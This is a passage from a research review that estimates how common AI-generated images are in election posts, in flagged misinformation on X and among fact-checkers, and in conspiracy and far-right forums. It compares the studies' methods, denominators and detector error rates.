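- **Non-political:** is artistic or has nothing to do with politics.

The team calls these categories "communicative intent", meaning the message a post seems to carry. The author may have meant something else.

Benign posts were the most common kind of flagged post, and together with non-political posts they made up 49.4% of the flagged total. The other five categories therefore account for about 3% of all the image posts collected. That 3% includes flattering portraits of party leaders and crude attacks that nobody would mistake for photographs, so it doesn't measure deception. The fabricated category comes closest to deepfakes in the narrow sense and was one of the less common. Flagged posts were far more often defamatory on X than on Bluesky, where most were benign or non-political.

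These categories overlap. A cartoon that mocks a party leader could be benign satire or defamation, and a fake photograph of a secret meeting could be fabricated or conspiratorial. The model was limited to one category per image, and the paper does not report any manual check of the results. The split between harmless and other images is therefore less certain than the count of flagged images.

### European campaigns

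European researchers have mostly followed lists of political accounts instead of searching everyone's posts. For HEIO's *Dutch Parliamentary Elections 2025* (2026), a consortium of five organisations collected more than 65,000 posts from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X between September 17 and election day, October 29, 2025. The posts came from 3,448 accounts belonging to parties, candidates, commentators, meme pages and influencers. The consortium found AI-generated or AI-altered pictures or video in 845 posts, about 1.3% of the total.

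This figure is so low partly because of how it was measured. A commercial detector, SightEngine, scored every picture and video still, and trained assistants then checked everything that scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which should have removed most false positives. The figure is also a share of all the accounts' public posts, including those without pictures or video. If half the posts had neither, the share among the rest would be 2.6%.

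Some parties used the tools far more than this average. Democracy Reporting International found that in the German election of February 2025, about 7% of Facebook and Instagram posts by accounts of the far-right party AfD contained AI-generated content. It also found that the AfD used such content more than any other party, so the figure doesn't represent German political posts in general.

Other European reports count AI-generated images without giving a total to compare them with. The University of Amsterdam's *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) reported 192 posts with AI-generated visuals in the first ten days of monitoring the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026. The researchers followed parties and candidates in 30 municipalities, along with national party accounts and some influencers, but the announcement doesn't give the total number of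 posts. Of the 192, 46 came from the city of Lelystad, and candidates of a single party, the PVV, posted 37 of those, so a few candidates can evidently change a local count substantially.

Surveys produce much larger numbers because they count people rather than posts. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, describes a telephone poll of 1,000 adults in March 2026, in which 73% said they had come across AI-generated content on social media. Remembering one picture or video is enough to be included in the 73%, so the share of posts could still be as low as the Dutch one. The result also depends on whether people recognise AI-generated content.

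### An audit of four platforms under EU law

The most recent hand count comes from *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube prominently marked realistic fakes. The EU's Digital Services Act lists such marking as one way for the largest platforms to meet their obligation to reduce risks to elections and public debate.

At the end of August 2026, they searched each platform with fresh accounts. They used fifteen keywords related to public risks, such as "war", "trump", "migrants" and "storm", and five about AI itself, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". They ended up with 10,722 posts. Those from Instagram and YouTube were all short videos, while those from X included both images and videos. Some posts were several years old, because platforms still recommend older material.

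Three of the researchers then coded a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. They judged 177 of them (35%) to be wholly or partly generated or manipulated. That is far too high to be an estimate for political content, because a fifth of the sample came from searches for AI. Excluding digital graphics that a person could have made with ordinary software leaves 141 posts (28%), a few of which may be computer-game footage or other 3D rendering.

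The 400 posts from the risk keywords are more useful. The team classed 43 of them (11%) as deepfakes. Its definition, derived from the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines, covers realistic depictions of anything that exists or could plausibly exist, if viewers would take them for authentic, so an invented flood in an invented town can qualify. This is broader than the narrow sense of "deepfake", but it excludes cartoons and other obviously AI-generated images, so the share of all AI-generated content in those 400 posts must have been higher than 11%.

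The 11% is also uncertain. For most of the sample, two researchers coded each post separately, and they agreed on the deepfake label 84% of the time before discussing their differences. They called something generated only if they could see clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Some of the keywords, such as "kids" and "celebrity", bring in posts that have little to do with politics.

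Only 14 of the 43 deepfakes (33%) carried a platform label. Labels were more common on posts found through the AI keywords, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" in a caption are also willing to tick the platform's disclosure box. Of all the AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts in the sample, 58% had either a platform label or a visible mark, such as a generator's watermark.

AI labels are a poor measure of how common AI-generated images are, because platforms label them differently. Among posts collected with risk keywords in the full dataset, 19% on Instagram had an AI label, compared with 11% on TikTok, 5% on YouTube and 1% on X. Some of the gap between Instagram and X must come from labeling practice, though nobody knows how much. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files from ten AI tools to the four platforms, Instagram labeled 14 of 17 and X labeled 7 of 17. X also doesn't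 require users to label their own AI-generated posts.

Campaign material carries labels even less often. About 90% of the AI-generated posts in the Dutch municipal campaign had no disclosure. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) found that most AI-generated content from parties in France's 2026 municipal elections was also unlabeled, even when the files contained a watermark. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no disclosure on any of the 505 candid
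 posts with flagged images that they checked on X, though some of those images were presumably real and needed none.

### Comparing the figures

The table below lists the main results by the date when each period of data collection began.

| Study | Setting | Unit | Number | AI-generated | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | US candidates, mostly on X, 2023–2025 | Images | 104,562 | 6.1% | GPT-5.4-mini |
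| Chang and colleagues | Instagram, US election, April–August 2024 | Images | 239,526 | 5.2% | OpenAI's detector |
| Chen and colleagues | X, US election, July–September 2024 | Images | 2.2 million | 12.3% | GPT-4o |
| Livernoche and colleagues | X, Canadian election, April 2025 | Image posts | 121,168 | 7.9% | Trained detector |
| Livernoche and colleagues | Bluesky, same week | Image posts | 65,170 | 2.2% | Trained detector |
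| Livernoche and colleagues | Reddit, same week | Image posts | 1,440 | 3.3% | Trained detector |
| HEIO | Political accounts on four platforms, Dutch election, September–October 2025 | All posts | Over 65,000 | 1.3% | Detector, then hand check |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | Four platforms, risk keywords, August 2026 | Recommended posts | 400 | 11% (deepfakes only) | Hand coding |

The two general figures for X, 12.3% in the US in 2024 and 7.9% in Canada in 2025, are not evidence of a decline, because they come from different countries and different detectors, and the Canadian team left out reposts and small accounts. Correcting for errors could even reverse the order, since the Canadian figure rises to about 9% and the US figure may fall to about 6%.

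The US figures also can't show that X had more AI-generated images than Instagram. The two studies cover the same campaign and overlap for about six weeks, but the researchers used different keywords and detectors. Either difference could produce a gap of seven percentage points.

The choice of keywords affects the measured share of deepfakes. In the EU audit, 11% of the posts found with risk keywords were deepfakes, compared with 32% of those found with AI keywords, on the same platforms and with the same coders. No election study searched for AI terms so directly, but milder versions of the problem are hard to avoid, because a search for a candidate's name will find a different mix of memes, news photographs and campaign posters from a search for a policy issue.

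The Dutch parliamentary figure and the audit's 11% are especially far apart, and much of the gap is probably due to how the researchers found the posts. The Dutch team collected everything posted by a fixed list of accounts, while the auditors collected what the platforms recommended to a new user who searched for words like "war" and "explosion", which are common subjects of fake footage. The share can be even higher in search results. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a June 2025 audit in which about a quarter of the top results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok contained AI-generated content, though those hashtags were not specifically political.

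Comparisons within a single study are much safer than comparisons between studies. X had a higher share of AI-generated images than Bluesky during the Canadian election, and on Instagram the leading accounts had a higher share than accounts in general. The comparison between US candidates and other X users is a little weaker, but it has some support because the same model classified images from both groups.

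No study gives the AI-generated share of all political images on any platform in late 2026. The audit is the most recent source, but it covers only a few hundred posts, most of them videos. The large counts for X date from 2024 and April 2025, so they mostly reflect older tools. All the counts in the table come from public material, so they don't apply to private chats on WhatsApp and similar apps.

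## How much flagged misinformation is AI-generated, and how fast has that grown?

Volunteers and fact-checkers flag only a small part of what people post. Published figures for the AI-generated share of this flagged content range from about 0.2% in 2023 to nearly a quarter in 2026. The share did grow, but much of the apparent increase comes from changes in what people counted.

### Flagged posts on X

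The earliest figure comes from *The spread of synthetic media on X*, whose data begins in December 2022, when Community Notes opened worldwide. The researchers searched the notes for terms such as "deepfake" and "AI-generated media" and found 682 posts. They checked each post by hand and dropped those that had disappeared, had no media or were not synthetic. About 560 remained (the paper gives both 556 and 566).

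Flagged synthetic posts peaked at just over 0.6% of all posts with Community Notes in March 2023, then settled at around 0.2% from June to September. The peak followed the March 15 release of Midjourney V5, which people used to make pictures of Donald Trump being arrested and Pope Francis in a puffer jacket. Total views of flagged synthetic posts rose month by month after April because Community Notes was growing, even though their share of posts with notes did not rise. Most of these posts were not political.

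Drolsbach and colleagues found that 6,024 (7.33%) of the 82,076 posts with a published note from January 2023 to January 2025 were AI-generated. About half of the 82,076 posts were in English, and the next most common languages were Japanese and Spanish. The AI-generated posts were more often about entertainment than the other misleading posts were, and less often negative in tone (61% compared with 72%).

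Nearly a third of the other misleading posts had no picture or video, compared with 13% of the AI-generated ones, which lowers the AI-generated share of all flagged posts. The study's breakdown by type of media implies that about 9% of the flagged posts with images were AI-generated, about 9% of those with videos, and 3% of those with neither. The 9% figure for posts with images is the better one to compare with other counts of images.

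The shares are higher in CONVEX, the dataset used for the detector test described earlier, which runs to January 2026. In it, 16.3% of notes on images and 12.8% of notes on videos concern AI-generated material. To build it, Chrysidis and colleagues started with the 1.8 million notes since January 2021 whose writers had marked a post as misleading. They kept notes that contained words such as "photo" or "footage" and downloaded the posts that were still online. That left 66,135 note-post pairs for images and 86,131 for videos.

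The labels came from the mix of keywords and Gemma 3 described earlier. "Reused photo" in a note pointed to a miscaptioned image, "photoshopped" to an edited one and "synthetic image" to an AI-generated one. If the keyword and Gemma 3 labels differed, the team ran the model again and included the keyword result in its input, so the deciding run wasn't independent.

The team checked 600 pairs by hand and confirmed 91% of the AI-generated labels for images and 87% for videos. Errors in the other categories could also affect the estimate, because those categories are much larger. If the 9% of AI-generated image labels that failed the check were wrong and the other categories contained no AI-generated images, the true share of AI-generated images would be about 15%. If every error in the other categories was a missed AI-generated image, the share would be about 21%.

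### Why real pictures still lead

Miscaptioned material made up 60.2% of the image notes in CONVEX and 75.6% of the video notes. Edited material came to 23.3% and 9.3%.

People can convincingly pass off real footage of one riot as footage of another. During the protests in Iran in January 2026, people in Europe shared videos of incidents in Greece from two months earlier as scenes from Iran, according to *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026), a monthly brief from the EU-funded European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which has a network of fact-checkers. AI-generated footage of the same protests circulated alongside the old videos.

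Real material has a bigger lead among videos than among images, probably because AI video tools were poor for most of the period that CONVEX covers. Videos have also been harder to alter convincingly than photographs, which fits the lower share of edited videos.

Some of the lead may come from how volunteers check posts. A contributor who suspects a miscaptioned photograph can run a reverse image search and link to the original, with its true date and place. A wholly AI-generated image has no original to find, so the contributor has to argue from odd details, the result from an AI detector or the absence of any other record of the event. Volunteers may therefore catch a larger share of miscaptioned pictures than AI-generated ones.

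The British fact-checker Full Fact also found that misleading use of genuine information was more common than outright fabrication, according to a report described in Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

### Surges and new generators

The monthly number of notes on AI-generated material in CONVEX rose steadily and then faster, especially for video. Chrysidis and colleagues compared the rises with the release dates of popular generators. Notes on images increased around August 2024, which they give as the date of DALL-E 3's public release, around April 2025, when GPT-4o's image generation reached free users, and again with the release of Google's Nano Banana Pro. Notes on videos jumped after Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 came out.

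Among the posts that Community Notes volunteers challenged, AI-generated material became more common relative to edited material. Growth in Community Notes doesn't explain this change, because more volunteers writing more notes should also have increased the number of notes on edited media, which stayed roughly level over the same period.

The match between rises and individual releases is weaker evidence, because companies release new generators so often that almost any rise will fall close to one. August 2024 was also the middle of a US presidential campaign. The video surge is the most convincing case because the tools changed so much at that point.

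The increase after a release can also be temporary. After March 2023, the AI-generated share of posts with notes fell by about two thirds within a few months, although Midjourney V5 was still available. A few very popular pictures had caused much of the peak, and the novelty had presumably worn off by summer.

### Fact-checkers' tallies

EDMO surveys its fact-checking network each month, asking how many articles each organisation published and how many dealt with AI-generated or AI-altered material. The network has 55 members, according to an interview published by the EESC, an EU advisory body, but not all of them reply.

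In October 2025, EDMO's network published 1,722 fact checks, and NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) reports that 210 of them, about 12%, were about AI. That was a record at the time, according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025). EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) reported another record for December, and January 2026 was higher still. The share has since fallen to 15% in September 2026, the same as in June, after a drop in August, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026).

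| Month | Organisations replying | Fact checks | About AI material | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 32 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 38 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| January 2026 | 34 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% |
| September 2026 | 35 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

The news probably explains much of the January figure. That month, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Iranians protested against their government, and federal immigration agents killed two people in Minneapolis. People made AI videos and images of all three, often to earn money from the views. The tools didn't get worse between January and September, so the share must have fallen for some other reason, such as calmer news or a change in what fact-checkers chose to cover.

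The total of 235 counts articles, and several organisations may each write one about the same fake. In September, AI-generated images and videos of Ukrainians being dragged off to the army went viral in many European countries, so a few fakes could account for many of the articles. The total also includes articles about fakes with little political content, such as videos of floods in Nepal and a volcanic eruption in Indonesia.

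Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (October 2026) gives a higher share, with AI-generated false content making up nearly a quarter of everything the organisation fact checks, including claims from politicians' speeches and newspapers. Many of those claims involve no picture, so the AI-generated share of the pictures and videos it checks must be higher than a quarter, unless many of the AI cases are text or audio. Some could be. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint study with the University of Westminster, covers 112 examples, including fabricated audio and false statements by chatbots.

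Full Fact's earlier numbers suggest a steep rise, from four fact checks with suspected AI involvement in November 2024 to at least 27 in October 2025. *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) presents these numbers as anecdotal, not as a rigorous count. They are also hard to reconcile with the later figure. Full Fact published just over 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, about 63 a month, so 27 would be more than 40% of an average month's output. Either October 2025 was unusual or the two figures were counted differently.

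### Why the figures don't form one growth curve

The main figures are 0.2%, 7.3%, 16.3% and almost 25%. The difference between the first two can't simply be growth over time, because the months with 0.2% fall inside the period that produced the 7.3%. The figures therefore don't establish a more than hundredfold increase in about three years.

Most of the difference between the early count and CONVEX comes from the denominator. The early count's 0.2% is a share of all posts with notes, including text-only posts, while CONVEX's 16.3% is a share of notes that mention an image. CONVEX contains about 21,800 notes on AI-generated images and videos, which is only 1.2% of the 1.8 million notes it was drawn from. That share is a minimum, because CONVEX leaves out posts that had disappeared and notes that didn't use its keywords. Still, using all notes as the denominator reduces the apparent increase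 from eightyfold to about sixfold.

The measured share of AI-generated posts also depends on which notes a study includes. Drolsbach and colleagues used only published notes, and raters are more likely to agree about some kinds of post than others. The averages in CONVEX can be used to estimate the effect within a single set of videos. Counting each post once, instead of once per note, raises the AI-generated share from 12.8% to about 15%. Keeping only posts on which raters reached a verdict raises it further, to about 17.5%.

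The early study's keyword search has the opposite bias, because it finds only notes that use one of its terms for AI. Many of the notes in CONVEX never mention AI. If the 2023 notes were similar, the search would have missed a substantial part of what a language model might have found.

The AI-generated share of flagged misinformation also depends on what gets attention. What volunteers notice can change from month to month, and the arrival of AI note writers affects the last months of CONVEX. Fact-checkers have limited staff, so if an election campaign produces many dubious statistics, the AI-generated share of their work can fall even if the number of AI-generated fakes stays the same.

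Flagged samples miss the fakes that nobody notices. Gulf Today reported that in a YouGov poll for Full Fact, only 3% of people said they found it very easy to tell whether an online video was real or AI-generated. Obvious jokes often go unflagged too. Better generators can therefore raise the count by making some fakes believable enough to deserve a note, or lower it by making others too convincing for anyone to suspect.

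Trends within one series are more reliable than comparisons between series, though they still depend on what gets attention. CONVEX shows AI-generated material gaining on edited material up to January 2026. The EDMO figures rose from 12% to 20% in the winter of 2025–26 and were back down to 15% by the following June. Together, the two series are evidence of substantial growth from 2023 to early 2026, but not of a steady climb since then.

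### What happens after a post is challenged

A note on X has no public effect until raters agree that it is helpful. Chrysidis and colleagues measured several parts of this process:

| Type of post | Median wait for first note | Posts on which raters reached a verdict | Average notes needed for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned image | 9.4 hours | 28.4% | 1.47 |
| Edited image | 8.5 hours | 30.4% | 1.42 |
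| AI-generated image | 11.7 hours | 30.5% | 1.41 |
| Miscaptioned video | 9.1 hours | 29.5% | 1.41 |
| Edited video | 9.8 hours | 29.9% | 1.40 |
| AI-generated video | 11.3 hours | 36.2% | 1.26 |

AI-generated images take over two hours longer than miscaptioned ones to receive a first note. This may be because they tend to come from smaller accounts, so fewer contributors see them early, or because people take longer to suspect a convincing fake.

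These figures understate the wait for a public correction, because they measure the time until somebody writes the first note, not until X publishes one. They also leave out posts that never got a note. For about 70% of the AI-generated images that did get one, raters reached no verdict on whether the note was helpful, and they rated some of the other notes unhelpful.

Chrysidis and colleagues conclude that AI-generated content reaches consensus more quickly once someone flags it. Their evidence is that it needs fewer notes, which doesn't show that it takes fewer hours. AI-generated images are only about two percentage points more likely to get a verdict than miscaptioned images, and practically as likely as edited ones. The advantage is clearer for videos. Raters were more likely to reach a verdict on AI-generated videos, and they rated 81% of the notes on them helpful, compared with 71%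 for miscaptioned videos.

The team suggests that raters agree because AI-generated media still contains visible errors and because contributors cite outside tools as evidence. The type of question may matter too. People on both sides can accept a factual answer about whether a video was made with Sora, but they are less likely to agree on what a real photograph of a protest means, which contributors often have to explain in a note.

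Evidence on whether notes reduce reposting is mixed. Chrysidis and colleagues cite internal tests from the pilot period, in which users who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post. They also cite an analysis from after the wider launch that found no significant reduction in engagement, probably because the notes arrived too late.

Both results can be true because the pilot tests measured how people react when they see a note, while the later analysis measured overall engagement. Suppose a post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, 800 of them before a note could appear. If the note prevents 30% of the remaining 200, the total falls to 940, a 6% reduction. A difference that small would be easy to miss in noisy data.

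Neither result is specifically about AI-generated images. The first note takes longer to appear on these images, so it should be less useful on the original post. But if X's image matching works, people who see later copies get the correction from the start.

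## What is known about conspiracy and extremist forums?

Very few researchers have measured how common AI-generated images are inside conspiracy and extremist communities. The best figure comes from right-wing German channels on Telegram, where about 3% of images in the summer of 2024 were AI-generated. A study of 4chan's politics board describes 66 AI-generated images but can't be used to estimate how common they are there. Most other reports count examples but not the total number of images, so they don't give a rate. The "conspiratorial" images in the Canadian election study come from ordinary election posts, so they don't show how common AI-generated images are in conspiracy communities.

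### A count from German Telegram

*Weaponised Ambiguity* (Donner and Böswald, 2025) studied Telegram during the campaigns for three state elections in eastern Germany. The right-wing accounts it followed shared 78,973 images between July 15 and August 31, 2024. Most of the accounts came from a monitoring project that starts with channels chosen by experts and regularly adds relevant channels that others forward often.

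The researchers identified 158 AI-generated images in a representative sample of 5,402. They report the share as less than 5%, but the counts give 2.9%, with a sampling error of about plus or minus half a percentage point. In most of the 158, only part of the picture was AI-generated, such as the background of a montage, so a stricter definition would give a lower share.

The share is lower than most shares found in general election discussion on X. This is surprising, since Donner and Böswald chose these accounts partly because they expected them to be early and heavy users of AI tools. The methods and platforms differ too much to show that right-wing channels use AI less than other people do, but the result is evidence against the idea that AI-generated images had flooded these channels by 2024.

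More than a third of the AI-generated images were generic, including landscapes like those on stock photo sites. About 18% showed a well-known person or a close likeness, and 17% looked like photographs. Only three images (1.9%) met both criteria, which is how Donner and Böswald define a deepfake, or one in 1,800 of all the images they checked. The few apparent attempts to deceive nearly all showed general scenes of catastrophe rather than particular people.

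The 2.9% applies to a broad right-wing scene, not to conspiracy channels alone. To get a better figure, deciding which images are AI-generated is harder than collecting enough of them from such channels. Large collections are possible: GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a study of hateful memes that drew on 8.5 million images from 1,675 German-language far-right, conspiratorial and esoteric channels.

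Other reports count AI-generated content but give no total for all content, so the AI-generated share can't be calculated. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Generative AI and the German Far Right*, found 883 posts with AI-generated pictures, video or audio from 92 accounts on five platforms between April 2023 and November 2024. They searched by hand and aimed for about 200 posts per platform, so the split between platforms mostly reflects that target. In India, the Centre for the Study of Online Hate found 1,326 hateful AI-generated images and videos from 297 accounts over two years, according to Madhyamam's *Report finds right-wing media, groups using AI tools to spread anti-Muslim hate*.

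### The study of 4chan's /pol/

For *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025) collected about 900 images from April to July 2024. The abstract describes all of them as coming from /pol/, but more than 800 came from an X account that reposts pictures from the board. Only about 100 came directly from /pol/, from threads tagged "/mwg/" ("memetic warfare general"), where users share AI-generated pictures and advice on making them. The researchers also tried to collect images from an archive of old /pol/ threads, but the archive blocked automated collection.

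They ran the images through a detector from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and kept those that scored above 0.85. This left 100 images, and they analyzed the 66 unique ones. They don't report testing how often the detector errs on such images. It flagged only one image in nine, and since both sources specialize in AI-generated content, it probably missed many.

The researchers then wrote a short description of each image and grouped the images into overlapping themes. About 70% expressed strong far-right views, often by parodying public figures or attacking progressive movements. About 10% showed politicians in exaggerated or demeaning ways. Racist elements and antisemitic content each appeared in 28.8%, and Nazi-related imagery appeared in 9.1%. Around 20% belonged to wider internet meme culture, and 5% were playful and not political.

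It is not entirely clear what the 70% measures. The abstract gives almost the same share, 69.7%, for images that include recognizable figures, so both percentages may come from the same count, 46 of only 66 images, described in two ways.

None of these shares is a reliable estimate for /pol/ as a whole. Whoever runs the X account chose which pictures to repost and probably favored striking ones, while the /mwg/ threads exist for making propaganda. A random sample of the board's AI-generated images might contain more harmless pictures, or more hateful ones that the person running the account avoided for fear of suspension. The study also didn't compare these images with ordinary ones on /pol/, which could be just as extreme, so the results can't show that AI has made the board's pictures worse.

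### Pictures as proof, symbols and jokes

Research on conspiracy channels has focused on what images are used for. For *More than Memes*, Steffen (2025) collected 244,569 messages from October 2023 in 683 German-language Telegram channels known for spreading conspiracy theories. Images appeared in 38.5% of these messages and in 43% of messages from the same channels in November 2024. If 2.9% of the 2024 images were AI-generated, as in the right-wing channels, about one message in 80 would have carried one.

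Steffen used software to group similar images into topics, then labeled each topic by type. Photographs were the main type in 35% of the image topics in 2023 and 28% in 2024. Screenshots of news and social media rose from 22% to 43%, while memes made up only 2% in 2023 and 5% in 2024. Because topics differ in size, these percentages are not shares of images. They still suggest that conspiracy channels rely more on material that looks like documentation than on the memes researchers usually study.

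These communities use much of this material as proof. Steffen found maps, infographics and documentary-style photographs presented as evidence, screenshots that quoted supposed experts, and pictures that placed people together to suggest a hidden connection. *Visual Evidence and Counter-Knowledge* (Braune-Vásquez, 2025) examines how conspiracy communities on Telegram use photographs as proof, and the assumptions about photographic truth behind this practice. AI-generated pictures are useful for this because they can show events that never took place, such as a secret meeting. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas found far-right users generating scenes, such as crimes by migrants, for which they might have had no real pictures.

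Posters often don't need to generate a picture, though. In one of Steffen's examples, a channel posted an unaltered Al Jazeera infographic with text hinting at a hidden plan for Gaza. The infographic made the claim look factual.

Other pictures symbolize a shared story. Flags, cheering crowds and portraits of heroes such as Trump or Elon Musk show members who is on their side, and caricatures show who the enemy is. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas found that AI-generated images, memes and songs help create this sense of identity in far-right groups. Such pictures can do this without being mistaken for photographs, so a study that counts only deceptive images will miss them.

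Cartoons and memes also ridicule official accounts, and the people who make them can say they were only joking. Donner and Böswald describe right-wing groups that provoke outrage with AI-generated scenes too vague to commit the group to a clear claim, then use the outrage to get publicity.

Truth Social may work differently from Telegram because much of its content starts with politicians and media figures, whose posts ordinary users then repost. *How Do “Truths” Become The Truth?*, a conference paper from August 2026, examines conspiracy images there. Its abstract reports a recent surge in image posts, particularly as generative AI has improved, but gives no numbers. The abstract also lists two research questions, whether conspiracy posts spread faster than other political posts and how pictures and text work together, but gives no results for either.

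### Fabricated pictures and the Epstein files

An image made as a joke can later be treated as proof. In early 2026 the US Justice Department released millions of documents about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender who died in 2019. People soon shared fake images of New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as a small child with Epstein. PolitiFact traced them to a parody account on X that describes itself as a source of AI videos and memes.

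The images appeared after the release of a 2009 email that placed Mamdani's mother at a party. Mamdani was already a teenager in 2009. According to Euronews (2026), the parody account later wrote that it had made Mamdani a baby on purpose. The impossible age was apparently meant to show that the images were a joke, but this clue only worked for viewers who knew the dates.

In the same week, thousands of accounts shared a picture of a bearded man in Tel Aviv as evidence that Epstein was alive. Tuquero (2026), in *Was Jeffrey Epstein recently spotted in Tel Aviv?*, found that it had first appeared in a Reddit forum for AI images. The uncropped version carried the logo of Gemini, Google's chatbot. People in the forum could tell that the picture was AI-generated, but cropping it and posting it elsewhere removed both clues. One post on X claiming that Israel had faked Epstein's death got 5 million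 views.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, has published view counts for two sets of Epstein fakes:

| Date | Items counted | Where | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | At least seven AI-generated images and one video of Trump with Epstein | Several platforms | Over 7.2 million |
| February 2026 | Seven AI-generated or altered images linking politicians to Epstein | X only | Over 21 million |

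The 2025 count appears in an article by Olson for NewsGuard, and Malay Mail (2025) lists what the count covers. The 2026 count comes from AFP's *AI, manipulated images falsely link some US politicians with Epstein* (2026). NewsGuard counted different pictures on different platforms after different news events, so the two totals don't show that the audience for such fakes tripled. It also looked at pictures that had already become popular, so typical fakes surely get far fewer views. The totals cover anyone who scrolled past, including people reading a debunking, so they are weak evidence about conspiracy communities.

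In October 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined supposed leaked images of satanic rituals on Epstein's island and found that someone had made or edited them with Google's AI. A month earlier, Lead Stories had traced an "Epstein files" video of people locked in cages to a 2025 production by a horror channel on YouTube. In that case, the only deception was a false caption. Both kinds of fake are fairly easy to check here because every file in the Justice Department's collection has a number, which a poster with a genuine file could cite.

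### Conspiracy videos on TikTok

The largest view counts come from TikTok. Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, examined two apparently linked accounts that posted conspiracy videos with what seemed to be AI-generated art and voices. By February 1, 2024, the English-language account had drawn more than 342 million views in about a year, and the Spanish-language account 329 million in about five months. These totals cover everything the accounts posted.

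In September 2023, NewsGuard found 17 TikTok accounts that used AI voices to narrate conspiracy theories about celebrities. By July 2024, it had found 41 that used AI narration for political misinformation in English and French, according to *TikTok Content Farms Use AI Voiceovers to Mass-Produce Political Misinformation* (Palmer and Huet, 2024). These accounts were counted for their AI audio, and the pictures in their videos may be ordinary stock footage.

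Media Matters argued that TikTok encouraged conspiracy videos by paying creators only for videos longer than a minute. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) tested part of this idea on 1.5 million US videos that were at least a minute long. The average length of videos rose slightly after the payments began, but the researchers found no specific effect on conspiracy videos. This weakens the claim for conspiracy videos in general, but AI-generated ones are much cheaper to produce and could respond to payments even if the rest did not.

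The researchers found conspiracy videos by searching for hashtags that signal such content, so their estimate of how common these videos are is a minimum. Labels would be little help in identifying which of the videos are AI-generated. In *Agentic AI Accounts*, AI Forensics estimates that TikTok itself labels less than 1.38% of AI content, and that the automated accounts it studied left half of their AI content unlabeled.

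### How researchers have measured art forums

*Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024) is the kind of study that conspiracy forums lack. It used the complete archives of 57 art subreddits up to the end of 2023, with about 5.9 million image posts. It searched titles and comments for 68 AI-related terms, then used GPT-4o to determine whether the poster had disclosed that the image was AI-generated or another user had accused the poster of using AI.

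Disclosed and suspected AI posts together made up 0.49% of image posts in 2022 and 2023. Disclosed posts peaked in August 2022, around the release of Stable Diffusion, and then declined, while accusations of AI use started rising later and stayed high for longer. One account made 602 AI posts in early 2022, about a tenth of all disclosed posts.

The team also compared forums with different rules. In the 24 subreddits that banned AI images, newcomers made 25% of the disclosed AI posts but only 7% of all image posts. The shares were similar in the 33 subreddits whose rules didn't mention AI. But of the newcomers whose first post was a disclosed AI image, 8.6% were still posting a month later in forums with a ban, compared with 17.8% in the others. A ban seems to discourage these people from staying, though forums that adopt bans may have been less welcoming to begin with.

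A study of a conspiracy forum could copy most of this design, since archives of public subreddits such as r/conspiracy are available. But it would need a different way to identify AI images from the one Matatov and colleagues used, because people who post AI pictures as leaked evidence have good reason not to name the tool, even if people who post them as art may be willing to. Researchers would have to check the images themselves, ideally by hand-coding a random sample from each month.

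Comparing forums by their rules would also be difficult, because few political forums have rules about AI. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of subreddits with such a rule doubled from 0.6% in July 2023 to 1.2% in November 2024. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, it rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. Based on the paper's figures, about one in five art forums with published rules had a rule about AI, compared with one in 100 political forums. Only about 23 political forums on Reddit had one, and some of those may be too small or too quiet to study.

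## How do reposts carry such images through Reddit?

A crosspost on Reddit records the earlier post, and researchers can match links to the same image file. But when someone saves a picture and uploads it again, nothing in the new post shows where it came from. To follow an image, researchers have to decide which posts contain copies of it and then guess who copied from whom.

*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, posted December 2025) examines how images spread through five political and conspiracy forums on Reddit. It reports that images flagged as both AI-generated and misinformation spread through much longer chains of posts than other images. The finding is weak, because the paper's method tends to produce long chains whatever the images are, and many of its labels are probably wrong.

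### Labeling and grouping the posts

The team collected 5,660 posts from r/conspiracy, r/politics, r/conservative, r/deepfakes and r/propagandaposters. Many of the posters shared in r/propagandaposters are historical. An automatic filter first removed images that were not safe for work, which would have included sexual deepfakes. The filter's decisions matched human judgment on 95 of 100 test images.

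The team then used a classifier to detect misinformation. They trained it on more than 110,000 examples from Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts labeled true or fake. Its output matched human judgments of 100 post titles about 79.5% of the time. If it erred equally often on titles with and without misinformation, and 10 of every 100 titles were misinformation, most of the titles it flagged would not be misinformation.

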